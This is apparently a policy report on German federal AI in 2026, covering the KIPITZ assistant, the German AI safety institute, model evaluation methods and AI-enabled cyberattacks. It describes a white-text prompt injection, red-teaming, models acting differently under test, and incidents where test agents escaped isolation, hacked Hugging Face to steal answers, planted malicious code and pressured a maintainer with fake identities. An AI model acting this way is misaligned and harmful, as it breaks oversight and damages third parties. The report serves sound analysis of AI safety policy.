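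KIPITZ can give wrong answers even when no one has breached its security. It may miss the passage about noise at a primary school, or the model may invent an objection that nobody made. Tiemann and Wachsmann could not establish conclusively whether the seven systems they compared had methods for checking the accuracy of the output. They found few practical approaches and considered references to source documents the best available check. But references only help an official check what the model has written, so the official won't find the missing passage about the school by checking them.

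Attackers can hide instructions to the AI in a document. For example, someone who supports the railway could submit a letter containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to describe all noise complaints as minor. The official doesn't see the instruction, but KIPITZ extracts it with the rest of the letter. The model then receives the official's question and the attacker's instruction as parts of the same text, and models do not reliably keep the two apart. The summary can therefore be biased even when the encryption and the data centre work as intended.

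Security requirements help more with agents, AI systems that carry out several steps on their own, such as searching a database and then sending an email. An agent can't leak personnel files it can't open, and a log lets the office reconstruct what the agent did. But access rules won't stop an agent that is allowed to send emails from sending a wrong one. Similarly, a secure platform can still run AI-generated code that has flaws.

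BMDS did address the models briefly. It wanted the platform to run AI applications in a "secure and reproducible" way and named "model governance" as an example of the monitoring applicants should have. Neither phrase sets a limit on errors or requires a test against hidden instructions. BSI has had a catalogue for AI cloud services, AIC4, since 2021, with criteria for robustness, reliability and bias. BMDS refers its own staff to AIC4 in the guidelines but doesn't mention it in the tender notice.

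This division of labour is defensible because a platform can host dozens of models, and one that is good enough for drafting a press release may be too unreliable for assessing objections. In its guidelines, BMDS requires the responsible authority to test each AI system before and during use, including against attacks and manipulated data. That gives many authorities a difficult technical job, and small ones may have no one who can do it. The government's new AI safety institute could help by testing the underlying models.

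### How sovereign is the platform?

German policy breaks digital sovereignty down into three aims: being able to change supplier, shape the technology, and influence the companies that sell it. *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung* (Wachsmann, Goldacker and colleagues, 2025) assesses 33 federal language-model projects against these aims. By this standard, sovereignty is a matter of degree, and a state can score well on one aim and badly on another.

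Supporters of the contract point out that no American cloud company won any part of it. Digital minister Wildberger said the platform would run on "infrastructure that we control ourselves", as quoted by T-Systems. Telekom and STACKIT control the machines, so the state has control only through the contract. But German courts can enforce that contract, and a foreign government would find it much harder to order either company to cut off a German ministry.

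Critics can point to dependence on foreign suppliers in the layers above and below the cloud. BMDS wanted GPU clusters with NVLink 3.0 "or comparable". NVLink is a connection technology from the American chip company Nvidia. Wachsmann and colleagues cite a survey by the industry association Bitkom in which 83 percent of companies considered themselves strongly or fairly dependent on semiconductor imports, and 67 percent on AI imports.

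Wachsmann and colleagues found that federal projects also relied mainly on non-European open-source models. When they asked project leaders to divide 100 points among their reasons for choosing a model, performance received about 20 on average and cost about 12. Geopolitics received less, though six projects gave it more than ten points. The data is from early 2025, so the models have surely changed, but the reasons for choosing them may not have. In the guidelines, BMDS prefers models with a transparent training process and freely available parameters, but this preference doesn't concern where a model comes from.

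An open model creates less dependence than a foreign cloud. Once ITZBund has downloaded a model, the developer can't switch it off or see what officials type into it. But ITZBund still depends on that developer, or a competitor, for the next version, and it takes on whatever gaps and biases the training left. Wachsmann and colleagues therefore recommend that the government examine developing an open European model of its own.

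The new platform is more sovereign than Google's cloud would have been but less sovereign than a government data centre. Wachsmann and colleagues saw little danger that federal AI projects would leave the state open to blackmail, for three reasons: the models mostly ran on the state's own hardware, the projects could replace them without great effort, and no outside company was essential to running the applications. Moving KIPITZ from its 2025 setup to Telekom or STACKIT removes the first reason and weakens the third. The move may still be worthwhile, because the companies can probably add computing power faster than ITZBund.

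The practical difference would appear in a serious conflict with the United States. If federal offices rented an American cloud, the US government could order the operator to stop service, and the offices could lose their AI assistants the same day. With Telekom and STACKIT, the Nvidia chips and AI models already installed would keep working. Problems would arise later, when the chips needed replacing and the models became outdated.

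## June to September 2026: Germany founds an AI safety institute

On 8 June 2026, about three weeks after BMDS signed the platform contract, the federal government decided to set up the German AISI, an institute that examines AI models themselves. It started work in Berlin on 31 August. Two existing authorities provide its core. It has no enforcement powers and no published budget.

### The decision and the start in Berlin

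The National Security Council, where ministers and security agency representatives meet under the chancellor, made the decision. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the institute is meant to pool the state's ability to analyse modern AI models, a job that BSI had done until then.

Germany had been slow to found an AI safety institute. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had joined other governments in promising to support such institutes and connect them with each other. By June 2026, nine other countries had one, according to *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom. The subject gained wider attention in Germany during a debate about Anthropic's model Mythos and possible attacks on the financial system, according to Wählisch's *What Germany's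 AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026). Digital minister Wildberger said the new institute would follow the British example (DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026)).

The institute opened without a photo call or ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). In its first phase it is "virtual", which presumably means that its experts remain employees of the authorities they come from. A BMDS spokesperson had already said in early August that the institute's core was operating.

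BMDS and the Federal Ministry of the Interior run the institute together. Invest in Berlin, the city's business promotion site, reports that BSI handles cybersecurity. The Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates Germany's energy, telecommunications, postal and railway networks, covers the wider safety of AI models. Roughly, BSI looks at what an attacker could do with a model, and the Bundesnetzagentur looks at harm a model could cause without an attacker.

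BMDS and the Interior Ministry did not announce how many posts or how much money the institute would get, and did not answer a press inquiry about this, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). Wählisch points out that France also chose a virtual structure, linking four existing organisations instead of creating a new legal entity.

### The institute's tasks

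The institute's main tasks are to evaluate capable AI models, analyse how AI affects security, and advise the federal government. The government hopes to recognise risks earlier and depend less on information from other countries. When BMDS announced the launch, it pointed to recent incidents and the growing risk that people lose control of very capable models.

The institute also exchanges technical information with France, the United Kingdom and the EU's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models. This can save a lot of work. If the British have spent two months testing a model, the Germans gain little by repeating every test, but they may want to test it against software that is common in German hospitals or power stations.

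In its early coverage, Die Zeit probably gives the institute a task that belongs to the National Security Council. The article's introduction says the institute will check laws for use in a crisis. An AI-generated summary on the same page assigns that review to the Council and names the "Sicherstellungs- und Vorsorgegesetze", laws that let the state secure supplies such as food or transport in an emergency. The summary is more plausible because lawyers in the ministries are better placed to review these laws than people who test AI models, and Fame Systems does not list the review among the tasks announced in August.

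### How an independent model evaluation works

An evaluation is independent if someone other than the developer chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results. The testers first need access to the model, and the kind of access they get limits what they can find out.

| Access | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer account | What any user can get from the released model | What the model could do if someone got round its safeguards |
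| Early access before release | The same, while the developer can still change the model | Differences between the tested and the released version |
| Version with reduced safeguards | What the model is capable of | How well the public version's safeguards work |
| The model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Its abilities and inner workings, on the testers' own computers | Safeguards that the developer runs outside the model |

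A test of whether a new model could break into a hospital's network, for example, would need a version with reduced safeguards, because the public version might refuse. The testers build a copy of such a network on isolated computers and put weaknesses into it. They keep the details secret, because a model that has seen the solution in its training data would look more capable than it is. They give the model a command line and other tools, limit its time and computing power, and tell it to reach the patient database. Then they record whether it finds a weak computer, steals a password, moves to other machines and finally opens the database.

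They have to repeat this many times, because a model can fail at a task on one attempt and succeed on the next. Even 20 failures in a row don't prove that the model can't do the task. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 14 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of failing all 20. An attacker who can make a thousand attempts would very likely succeed at least once even with a success rate of 1 percent.

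Poor instructions or missing tools also make a model look weaker than it is, and criminals may spend months finding a better setup. Some models behave differently when a situation looks like a test. A successful break-in therefore proves that the model can do it under those conditions, but a model that fails might still succeed with other testers or tools. To judge how worrying a success is, testers need a comparison, such as the results of older models or human experts on the same network.

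The safeguards need a separate test, known as red-teaming. Experts try to get the public version to help with the break-in, perhaps by posing as the hospital's security staff or by splitting the attack into steps that look harmless. A useful result would be the number of hours they needed.

Testing AI agents can itself cause harm. In July 2026, Wählisch reports, agents being evaluated by the UK's AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The testers had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. They discovered the behaviour themselves, disclosed it and set out to change their practices. The German institute will also have to decide whether to give agents internet access, since testing without it is safer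 but may not show what an agent would do online.

After the tests, the testers write a report. It should give the exact version of the model, its tools, the number of attempts and what they did not test, so that others can repeat the tests. The developer needs the technical details to fix problems, but publishing those details could help attackers, so there may be a confidential report for the government and a shorter public one. Bitkom wants regular reports to go to the ministries concerned, the Chancellery and the National Security Council.

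### Testing without a right of access

The German institute cannot order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or repair a safeguard. But it needs no one's permission to download open models, run them on its own computers and remove their safeguards. KIPITZ, the federal AI assistant, already uses such models, so the institute could help federal offices choose among models even if no American company cooperated.

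For closed models such as Mythos, it can buy an ordinary account once the model is on sale. But developers' terms of use often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and a developer could close the account. Serious testing before release requires the developer's agreement. By October, BSI had been in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not tested it.

The institute can also rely on partners. The British may share their findings, though a confidentiality agreement with the developer could prevent this. The AI Office can enforce the EU's AI Act against developers, but legal powers don't guarantee quick access either. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute modeled after the UK's AISI* reported in June that the EU was seeking access to the most advanced models for cybersecurity tests, but that there was no official word of any successful cooperation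 with Anthropic or OpenAI.

Bitkom believes that good research solves the problem. It says developers let the UK institute test unreleased models because they benefit from its competence. This is plausible, since a developer would rather hear about a dangerous flaw privately from a laboratory it trusts than read about it in the press. But a company that already works with the UK institute may see little use in a second government test, especially as every additional group with access could leak something.

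Wählisch also warns that, because access is voluntary, an institute could lose a company's cooperation by criticising it too forcefully. Companies can mention government tests in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found or whether the testers considered the company's response adequate. He wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand corrective action after a serious finding, and when the public should hear about it.

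### The dispute over the institute's scope

In August 2026 the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, published a detailed analysis of the German plans and later updated it to cover the launch. Pralle and colleagues, who wrote it, consider the scope of the German AI safety institute the most consequential open question.

The National Security Council seems to have been thinking mainly of cybersecurity. By the end of August, BMDS was describing a broader institute that would assess the opportunities of AI as well as its risks, pass findings on to companies and civil society, and take on more subjects in a second phase. BMDS did not specify the exact limits of the institute's remit.

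Bitkom wants the institute to cover only the most advanced models and only four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. It would leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and ethics to the bodies that already deal with them. Researchers from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and other institutions have proposed a broader institute. In CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, Kevin Baum, one of these researchers, describes it as an umbrella body that connects science, industry and the authorities. According to Wählisch, DFKI researchers also want it to cover privacy, human oversight and the use of AI in areas such as employment and healthcare.

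The broader institute would deal with harms that already affect people, such as AI systems wrongly rejecting job applicants. But testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons requires different experts from auditing recruitment software, and an institute that has not published a staff number is unlikely to do both well. For the first few years, the narrow version looks more realistic. Bitkom isn't a neutral adviser on this, though. By its own account, its members include nearly all the global players in the digital economy, and they have an obvious interest in an institute that stays away from consumer protection and has no power to regulate.

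Pralle and colleagues would choose which models to test by the danger they pose rather than by type. A specialised model that works with genetic sequences could help someone design a pathogen, even though it can't hold a conversation and might fall outside the AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. But they also warn that defining "frontier AI" too widely could overextend the institute.

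They also connect the institute's scope with its access to models, since a developer will hesitate to hand over an unreleased model to a scientific partner that could later become its regulator. The government and BSI have both said that the institute will not regulate. But one of its two hosts, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), announced on 29 July, a month before the launch, that it had become Germany's market surveillance authority for the AI Act. BSI also has enforcement powers in information security.

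If a developer tells the institute in confidence that a model sometimes gets round its restrictions, the Bundesnetzagentur might use this to ask the European Commission to act against the developer. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute could share only general findings with the two authorities, without details about individual companies. That would be hard while the institute consists of those authorities' own employees. Their suggestion also conflicts with what Wählisch wants, because a regulator that knows only that "some models" have a dangerous flaw can't order anyone to fix it. A possible compromise is to keep ordinary results confidential and agree with developers beforehand on a short list of findings serious enough to pass on.

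### A limited company for better pay

Wildberger has promised "top expertise from world-class experts", but Pralle and colleagues doubt that ordinary public-sector pay will attract such experts. AI companies compete for the same people. A rule called the Besserstellungsverbot also forbids German bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees earn.

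Their preferred solution is a limited liability company (GmbH) that belongs entirely to the federal government. The model is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which funds risky technology projects. A law of 2023, the SPRIND Act, gives it two freedoms that would be useful for an AI institute:

- SPRIND can decide for itself to pay more than the usual rates if it has compelling reasons.
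- It can manage 30 percent of its annual federal funding more freely and carry that money over into later years.

With an annual budget of €75 million and the same rule, the German institute could carry over up to €22.5 million. If a new model appeared in December and needed expensive tests, the institute could spend leftover money on them in the new year instead of having to use it within three weeks or lose it. The government would keep control as the only shareholder. It would appoint the director, could give instructions and would have extensive rights to information.

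Bitkom also wants a GmbH. It believes the cabinet could found one quickly, and a law would then allow higher pay and, later, access to classified material.

Pralle and colleagues concede that the legal form alone achieves little and that the freedoms depend on a law. SPRIND, for example, had already been a GmbH for about four years when the Bundestag passed the act. The British example also weakens the case for a company, because the UK institute belongs to a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and still pays more than the rest of the civil service. Germany needs the exemption on pay, and a GmbH is one way to organise it. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether German law would allow something similar within an ordinary authority.

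The government has not decided on the institute's long-term legal form and told the Bundestag in July 2026 that it could not yet give details. It chose two ministries and two authorities for the first phase, against Bitkom's advice to put one ministry clearly in charge.

### Berlin for the first phase

Bavaria campaigned for Munich to host the institute, and members of the Bundestag proposed Dresden and Darmstadt. Saarland had the most developed bid. Its capital, Saarbrücken, has the DFKI, the CISPA research centre for information security and two Max Planck institutes. The state's premier, Anke Rehlinger, also offered to help with the rent.

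According to *Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an* (2026), Politico reported in late August that the government had chosen Berlin for the institute. The government confirmed this at the launch. The decision covers only the first phase. Saarland's economy minister complained that he would have preferred one decision for the whole institute and said his state would try again in the second phase.

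Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin for the second phase as well. They expect the institute to spend much of its time advising ministries at short notice, sometimes with classified material, and they think recruiting will be easier in a capital city. Their argument depends on what the institute mainly does. An advisory office belongs near the ministries, but a laboratory whose staff mostly run tests could be in Saarbrücken and might find more colleagues there. The two existing authorities also have their headquarters in Bonn, so many of their experts may at first work with the Berlin institute by video call.

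### Budget, staff and access compared with the UK

The UK founded its institute in 2023 and, according to Bitkom, had attracted leading researchers and people from AI companies to it within eleven weeks. In 2026, the German institute is far behind the British one.

| | German AISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Not published | £66 million (about €76 million) |
| Staff | Not published | More than 250 |
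| Computing | No special arrangement announced | Priority access to public computing resources |
| Pay | No exemption announced | More competitive than the rest of the civil service |
| Unreleased models | No access announced | Voluntary access from developers |

The British figures, from Pralle and colleagues and from Bitkom, work out at up to about €300,000 a year per employee, including computing and all other costs. At that rate, a German institute with 30 people would cost around €9 million a year, a small sum for a federal government. It is harder to find 30 people who can test the newest models as well as their developers can.

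The Germans who want an institute on the British scale have suggested budgets from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. Bitkom asks for a total of at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. It wants the money released in stages, and only as the institute hires leading experts. This condition is sensible because an institute with a large budget and no suitable staff would probably spend the money on consultants.

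The UK institute's most valuable asset is its early access to AI models. It tested models from Anthropic's Mythos series and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for security risks before release, The Decoder reports. This gives the British government time to warn hospitals, banks and power companies before a model becomes widely available. But the UK institute also depends on voluntary cooperation, and Pralle and colleagues cite recent reports that it has had difficulties getting early access. Even if Germany matched the British budget, it could still have to wait for companies to offer access.

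### What the October answer adds

In late August, BMDS announced a second phase in which the institute would grow. According to printed paper 21/8727, the government still had no concrete plans for this in October. After nearly five months, it had decided where the institute would begin but little about how it would develop.

The common standards and test methods that the government wants would make results from different institutes easier to compare. If a model succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts to break into a test network, the German institute has a 41 percent chance of seeing at least one success in 5 attempts, while the British institute has a more than 99 percent chance in 50 attempts. The German institute could easily report that the model failed and the British institute that it succeeded, although both tested it on the same network. A common method would fix the number of attempts,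 the tools and the way successes are counted.

Agreeing on a test method is easier than agreeing on a safety standard in the stricter sense, which would also set a limit on how capable a model may be before its developer has to add safeguards or hold it back. Setting that limit is a political decision, and an institute without regulatory powers can only supply evidence for it. Bitkom recommends that Germany join the existing work of the British and American institutes and of the G7, and contribute to international standards through bodies such as ISO. This seems wise for a newcomer, because a separate German test method would make results harder to compare.

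As federal authorities, BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur could probably use the €250 million platform contract to order computing power for testing open models, although the contract does not fund the institute. They would be unwise to let an AI agent practise hacking on machines that also hold other offices' files.

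## July to December 2026: AI-enabled attacks and the state's own defences

On 25 October 2026, digital minister Wildberger said that defending networks had become a matter of speed. He said criminals use AI to find weaknesses and that he considers AI the most effective protection against them, according to ntv's *Digitalminister Wildberger will KI für Cybersicherheit einsetzen* (2026). BSI also warned in October that attackers will exploit known flaws sooner, which is probably right. But many of the worst known flaws in the federal ministries' IT are about ten years old, and attackers can find them without AI.

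### From a published flaw to an attack

Software makers usually try to keep a flaw secret until they have a repair for it, known as a patch. They then publish the patch with a description of the flaw, which gets a number in an international catalogue (a CVE number). Offices then have to check whether they use the software and, if so, test and install the patch. Meanwhile, attackers compare the software before and after the patch to work out what was wrong, write a program that takes advantage of the flaw, called an exploit, and search the internet for machines that still lack the patch.

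In 2017, users had almost two months to patch a serious Windows flaw before the malicious program WannaCry exploited it. Microsoft published the patch on 14 March. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released an exploit for the flaw that came from the American National Security Agency. On 12 May, WannaCry used that exploit to lock computers around the world, including some at the German railway company Deutsche Bahn. An office that needed 30 days to install the patch was protected against it by 13 April, 29 days before the attack.

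*Studie der externen Angriffsfläche der Bundesministerien-IT 2025* (Schulmann, 2026) puts the time to an exploit at about five days. At that pace, attackers would have had an exploit ready on 19 March 2017, and the same office would have been exposed for 25 days even if it had worked as fast as before.

AI could shorten the race further because writing an exploit takes skill, and some models have become good at it. For the ExploitGym test, researchers from Berkeley and other institutions asked AI agents to turn each of 898 real flaws in popular software into a working attack. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos succeeded with 157 flaws (about 17 percent), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 120 and GPT-5.4 with 54, according to results quoted by Willison (2026) in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. The other models managed fewer than 15 each.

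ExploitGym measures the step that worries BSI, turning a known flaw into an attack. It counts successes rather than hours, so it doesn't show how much time defenders lose. Thorsten Holz, one of the researchers, said in Science Media Center's *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also helped develop it. A model that fails four times out of five is still useful to an attacker, who often needs only one way in.

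### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of AI agents while testing how well they could hack. According to its technical report, OpenAI ran the tests in an isolated environment and had switched off certain safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents got round the isolation, reached the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

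OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research model that it used only internally, though a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. The company describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. Willison says more bluntly that the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the answers.

According to Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the agents were its own. Booth calls the breach serious but says its immediate consequences were limited. In May, agents in OpenAI's test environment had already begun communicating with each other in ways the company didn't expect, and in early July agents caused an outage there.

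The incident is good evidence that AI agents can break into a real company without a human planning the attack. It is weaker evidence of what criminals can do today, because they don't have OpenAI's unreleased model with its safeguards off. OpenAI says the guardrails around its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe, though this is the company's own judgement about a situation that didn't arise. Those guardrails would offer little protection if an open model reached the same level, because attackers can remove an open model's safeguards. OpenAI also warns that attackers may start to use groups of autonomous agents.

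Hesse reports that BSI examined the incident, but he gives no conclusion. BSI may have had little to work with beyond the companies' own accounts, because the most useful records of what the agents did belong to OpenAI and Hugging Face. It has good reason to take an interest, because many developers publish their open models on Hugging Face and federal offices use open models in KIPITZ. An intruder who altered a model file on Hugging Face could affect everyone who later downloaded it.

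### Mythos: contact, but no tests

Anthropic warned earlier in 2026 that Mythos could uncover flaws in operating systems, and delayed the model's release. The German government at first had no access to it, DPA reported in June.

The US government, which regarded AI of this kind as a potentially dangerous cyberweapon, then had access to it blocked, according to ntv's *US-Regierung gibt Blockade von Anthropics KI-Modellen auf* (2026). Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt responded on 16 June that Germany had to catch up in AI, or "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims" (dpa's *Minister* (2026)). The US government lifted the block around 1 July. During those few weeks, even an agreement between BSI and Anthropic might not have been enough to allow a German test.

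Nearly four months later, BSI was in contact with Anthropic but still had not tested Mythos. Hesse gives no reason. BSI may not have had suitable access, or it may have preferred to rely on British evaluations. A lobbying letter of 7 May, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), cites evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos autonomously carried out complex, multi-stage attacks on company networks. The letter is a second-hand source and may overstate the urgency, since it calls for political action on European AI for cybersecurity, but its account is consistent with the ExploitGym results.

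If BSI ran its own test with Mythos on a copy of a federal system, it could have the flaws Mythos finds repaired before an attacker discovered them. It can't do this just by talking to Anthropic. Willison argues more broadly that unequal access to the best models is making it harder to secure software.

### Why AI is hard to prove in an attack

On 18 November 2026, the government told the Bundestag that it had not yet been able to show that generative AI was used directly in security incidents at federal bodies. But it assumes that attackers already use AI to support their activities, according to the Bundestag's *KI-Einsatz bei Cyberangriffen nur eingeschränkt nachweisbar* (2026).

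These two positions are compatible because investigators normally see only what reaches the victim. Suppose an official opens an email in perfect German that appears to come from her IT department, and malicious software installs itself. The investigators have the email, the software and the server logs. A language model or a native speaker could have written the email. The software could also have come from a model or a person, because code carries no reliable mark of who or what produced it. If the attacker used AI to choose the official as a target, that happened on the attacker's side, where the investigators can't look.

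The speed of an attack can suggest that AI was involved but doesn't prove it, because attackers were using ordinary scripts to try thousands of passwords or scan thousands of servers long before language models existed. An AI agent may behave differently from a script, for instance by reading an error message and changing its approach within seconds, but a skilled team with good tools can look similar in a log.

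The AI company often has the best evidence, because it may be able to match a customer's requests to an attack. If the attacker runs an open model on their own computer, no company has such records. Hugging Face couldn't identify the model even in an unusually clear case. In its statement of 16 July, which Willison quotes, it recognised a system of AI agents but described the language model as "still not known". OpenAI volunteered the answer five days later, which a criminal would be very unlikely to do.

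The lack of proof is therefore weak evidence that attackers are avoiding AI. Investigators might find about as little proof even if attackers used AI in half of all attacks on federal bodies. But the government's assumption doesn't establish how common AI use is either, and a minister would need better data to justify a large programme on that basis.

Defenders would benefit more from measuring the time between a flaw's publication and the first attempt to exploit it on a federal system. BSI could do that without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. If the time fell from 20 days to 5, offices would have to install patches faster, whatever the cause.

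### What the ministries expose to the internet

In a study published in July 2026, Haya Schulmann, a professor of cybersecurity at Goethe University Frankfurt, examined how the ministries' IT looks to an attacker on the internet. The study is part of the work of ATHENE, Germany's national research centre for applied cybersecurity. It uses data from late 2025 and covers 15 ministries, the Chancellery and the authorities below them.

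Schulmann traced the ministries' 2,345 domains and the services behind them to the machines that run them, including those hosted by private companies. BSI, by contrast, monitors blocks of internet addresses that belong to the state. She thinks this approach made sense when the state ran most of its own servers but is now outdated.

| | BSI monitoring | ATHENE study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Address blocks that the state owns | Domains and services, whoever hosts them |
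| Active IP addresses | About 3,800 | About 36,100 |
| Of these, hosted externally or in a cloud | None | More than 21,700 |

Schulmann concludes from these figures that BSI misses almost 90 percent of the federal administration's active addresses. In the areas BSI doesn't cover, she found more than 12,100 flaws, faulty settings and other gaps. External hosting explains only about two thirds of the difference between her count and BSI's. She still counts roughly 14,400 addresses without the externally hosted ones, nearly four times as many as BSI. She and BSI may define an active address differently, or disagree about what belongs to the federal administration.

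Her main finding about the flaws themselves is that most of the trouble is old and banal:

- The ministries had 2,182 critical flaws, meaning flaws with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. Of these, 1,050 dated from 2015 to 2017.
- 32.5 percent of the certificates that websites and other services use to prove their identity had expired or were faulty.
- 45 percent of the email domains had no effective protection against forged senders.
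- The Foreign Office had let the registration of one of its campaign domains lapse, so a stranger could have taken it over and posed as the ministry.

Several ministries were also still running version 2.4.6 of the Apache web server, which is more than 12 years old. Support for it ended on 30 June 2024. When a new flaw in this version becomes public, a ministry can't patch it before attackers exploit it, because nobody supplies a patch. It has to replace the software. Until it does, the flaw stays open, so it matters little whether an attacker needs five days or five months.

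Schulmann contrasts the five days to an exploit with a ten-year delay in patching. That comparison is too harsh, because ten years is the most common age of the critical flaws that were still open, and the data leave out any flaw that an office closed within a week. A scan from outside may also count flaws that have been fixed, since suppliers sometimes repair software without changing the version number it displays. But even if a third of the critical flaws were false alarms, more than 1,400 would remain, and attackers can find ready-made exploits for many old flaws.

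By Schulmann's count, no ministry meets BSI's minimum standards, but she classes a ministry as non-compliant if even one service reachable from outside breaks a standard. A ministry with 999 sound services and one bad certificate therefore fails. She also cites a more informative result from the Federal Court of Audit, which found in 2025 that fewer than 10 percent of the government's 100 data centres met the minimum standards.

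Most of the exposed machines are outside the ministries themselves. In Schulmann's three examples (Interior, Labour and Finance), between 88 and 93 percent of the visible machines belong to subordinate authorities and contractors. Externally run systems had more and older flaws than those the authorities ran themselves, so Schulmann wants binding security requirements in every procurement and operating contract. An attack on another level of government can also harm a federal office. After the attack on parts of Berlin's state administration in August 2026, the AfD asked how it had affected federal bodies, and the government replied in November (Bundestag's *Cyberangriff auf Teile der Berliner Landesverwaltung* (2026)).

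The study is also relevant to the €250 million platform. Ministries with more kinds of technology had more flaws, with a correlation of 0.88. Schulmann acknowledges that much of this is due to size, because a large ministry has more of both. But she is still right that the government keeps adding platforms and rarely sets a date for switching off the old ones. An AI platform with excellent encryption does not protect a forgotten web server from 2013, and if offices keep running their old AI systems alongside it, they will have more to patch.

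### CyberGovSecure and its missing deadlines

The government's main answer to these weaknesses is CyberGovSecure, a cybersecurity programme that the cabinet adopted on 22 July 2026. According to Bitkom (2026), it governs how BMDS applies NIS-2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, in the federal administration. OpenAI's admission came the day before the cabinet adopted the programme but was not its origin.

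For the first time, the same rules are to apply to all ministries, with stricter requirements for work devices (*Bund beschließt strenge Regeln für Cyberschutz in Behörden* (2026)). BMDS chairs a steering committee that sets the strategy. The president of BSI, who is also the federal government's chief information security officer, coordinates the practical work with the ministries' security officers. BSI has identified nine areas for action.

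Rules alone have not achieved much so far. Bitkom called the programme an important step but pointed out that IT-Grundschutz, in force since 2017, was still not in place throughout the administration. Schulmann is more critical, objecting that the programme has no deadlines or budget, leaves target values undefined or lets the ministries set them, and makes each authority responsible for carrying it out. The government wants to check progress through reports that require little effort, and she expects that authorities will therefore assess themselves.

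She also sees a gap in the method. Under the programme, authorities are asked to inventory their IT, but they can only list systems they know about. If an agency built a campaign website in 2016 and everyone involved has since left, the site won't be in the inventory, and nobody will check it for flaws. A search from outside could find it the way an attacker would. Adding such a search seems cheap compared with the rest of the programme, and Schulmann has already shown that it works.

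The government keeps part of its spending on CyberGovSecure secret. On 3 December 2026, it told the Bundestag that information about individual security measures, external services and purchases could reveal how the administration protects itself (Bundestag's *Bundesregierung äußert sich zu Umsetzung von CyberGovSecure* (2026)). This is a good reason to withhold a list of products, because an attacker who knows which firewall a ministry bought can wait for the next flaw in it. It is a much weaker reason to withhold totals. If the government disclosed that it had spent, say, €40 million on the programme this year, the Bundestag could compare the sum with the work to be done, and attackers would learn almost nothing.

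A day later, the government explained how it responds to attacks in progress. The response depends on how critical the attack is, which the government judges mainly from BSI's warnings, according to the Bundestag's *Zuständigkeiten und Steuerung bei der Informationssicherheit* (2026). BSI can warn every office about a dangerous flaw in Apache without knowing which offices use it. But an office can only act on the warning if it knows that it has an Apache server, and it may not know this if its inventory is incomplete. The AfD submitted further questions about security checks and how flaws are handled. The Bundestag's *Schwachstellenmanagement in der Bundesverwaltung* (2026) summarised these questions on 1 December, and an answer would normally be due by the middle of the month.

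### Why there will be no overall risk report

The government says it is not planning such a report because it is already observing the field and European rules already exist. Both reasons have some merit. BSI can cover AI in its annual report on IT security in Germany. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

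A report would also soon be out of date. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4, so an official who had described the threat based on the older model would have had to rewrite the chapter a few months later.

But continuous observation is only useful to the public and the Bundestag if someone publishes the results. In its June position paper, Bitkom said the government didn't know in enough detail what the most advanced models can do and what effects they have. Bitkom was campaigning for the new AI safety institute at the time, but the answers given in the autumn tend to support its claim. BSI had not tested Mythos, and the government couldn't say from its own incidents how often attackers use AI. The AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because developers' reports to Brussels cover their models, not the condition of German federal IT.

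Members of the Bundestag have therefore had to collect the information through repeated written inquiries. A short yearly report would spare them some of this work. It would stay useful for longer if it repeated the same few measurements each year, such as how soon attackers exploit a new flaw and how long federal offices take to close it.

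## October 2026: no duty to disclose AI-generated code

The AfD's inquiry 21/8324 was about quality checks and the risk that AI tools put unnoticed flaws into federal software. The party's next inquiry, on Anthropic's model Mythos, dealt with finding flaws in existing code. The two concerns are related, because a flaw that a programmer overlooks matters more if an attacker can later use a model to find it.

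The government's answer on disclosure very probably responds to inquiry 21/8324. Both concern the use of AI to program federal software, and the Bundestag's press service filed its notices of both under the modernisation of the state. It published the notice of the answer 15 days after the notice of the inquiry, which is about the normal time for a reply. The other answer of 27 October, on AI safety, fits the Mythos inquiry better.

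### No duty "at present"

The government praises AI in software development cautiously. It says only that AI "can" improve quality and speed, and Hesse reports that the government rates coding assistants positively "in principle". The government's statement would still be true if a supplier used an assistant carelessly and delivered worse code faster.

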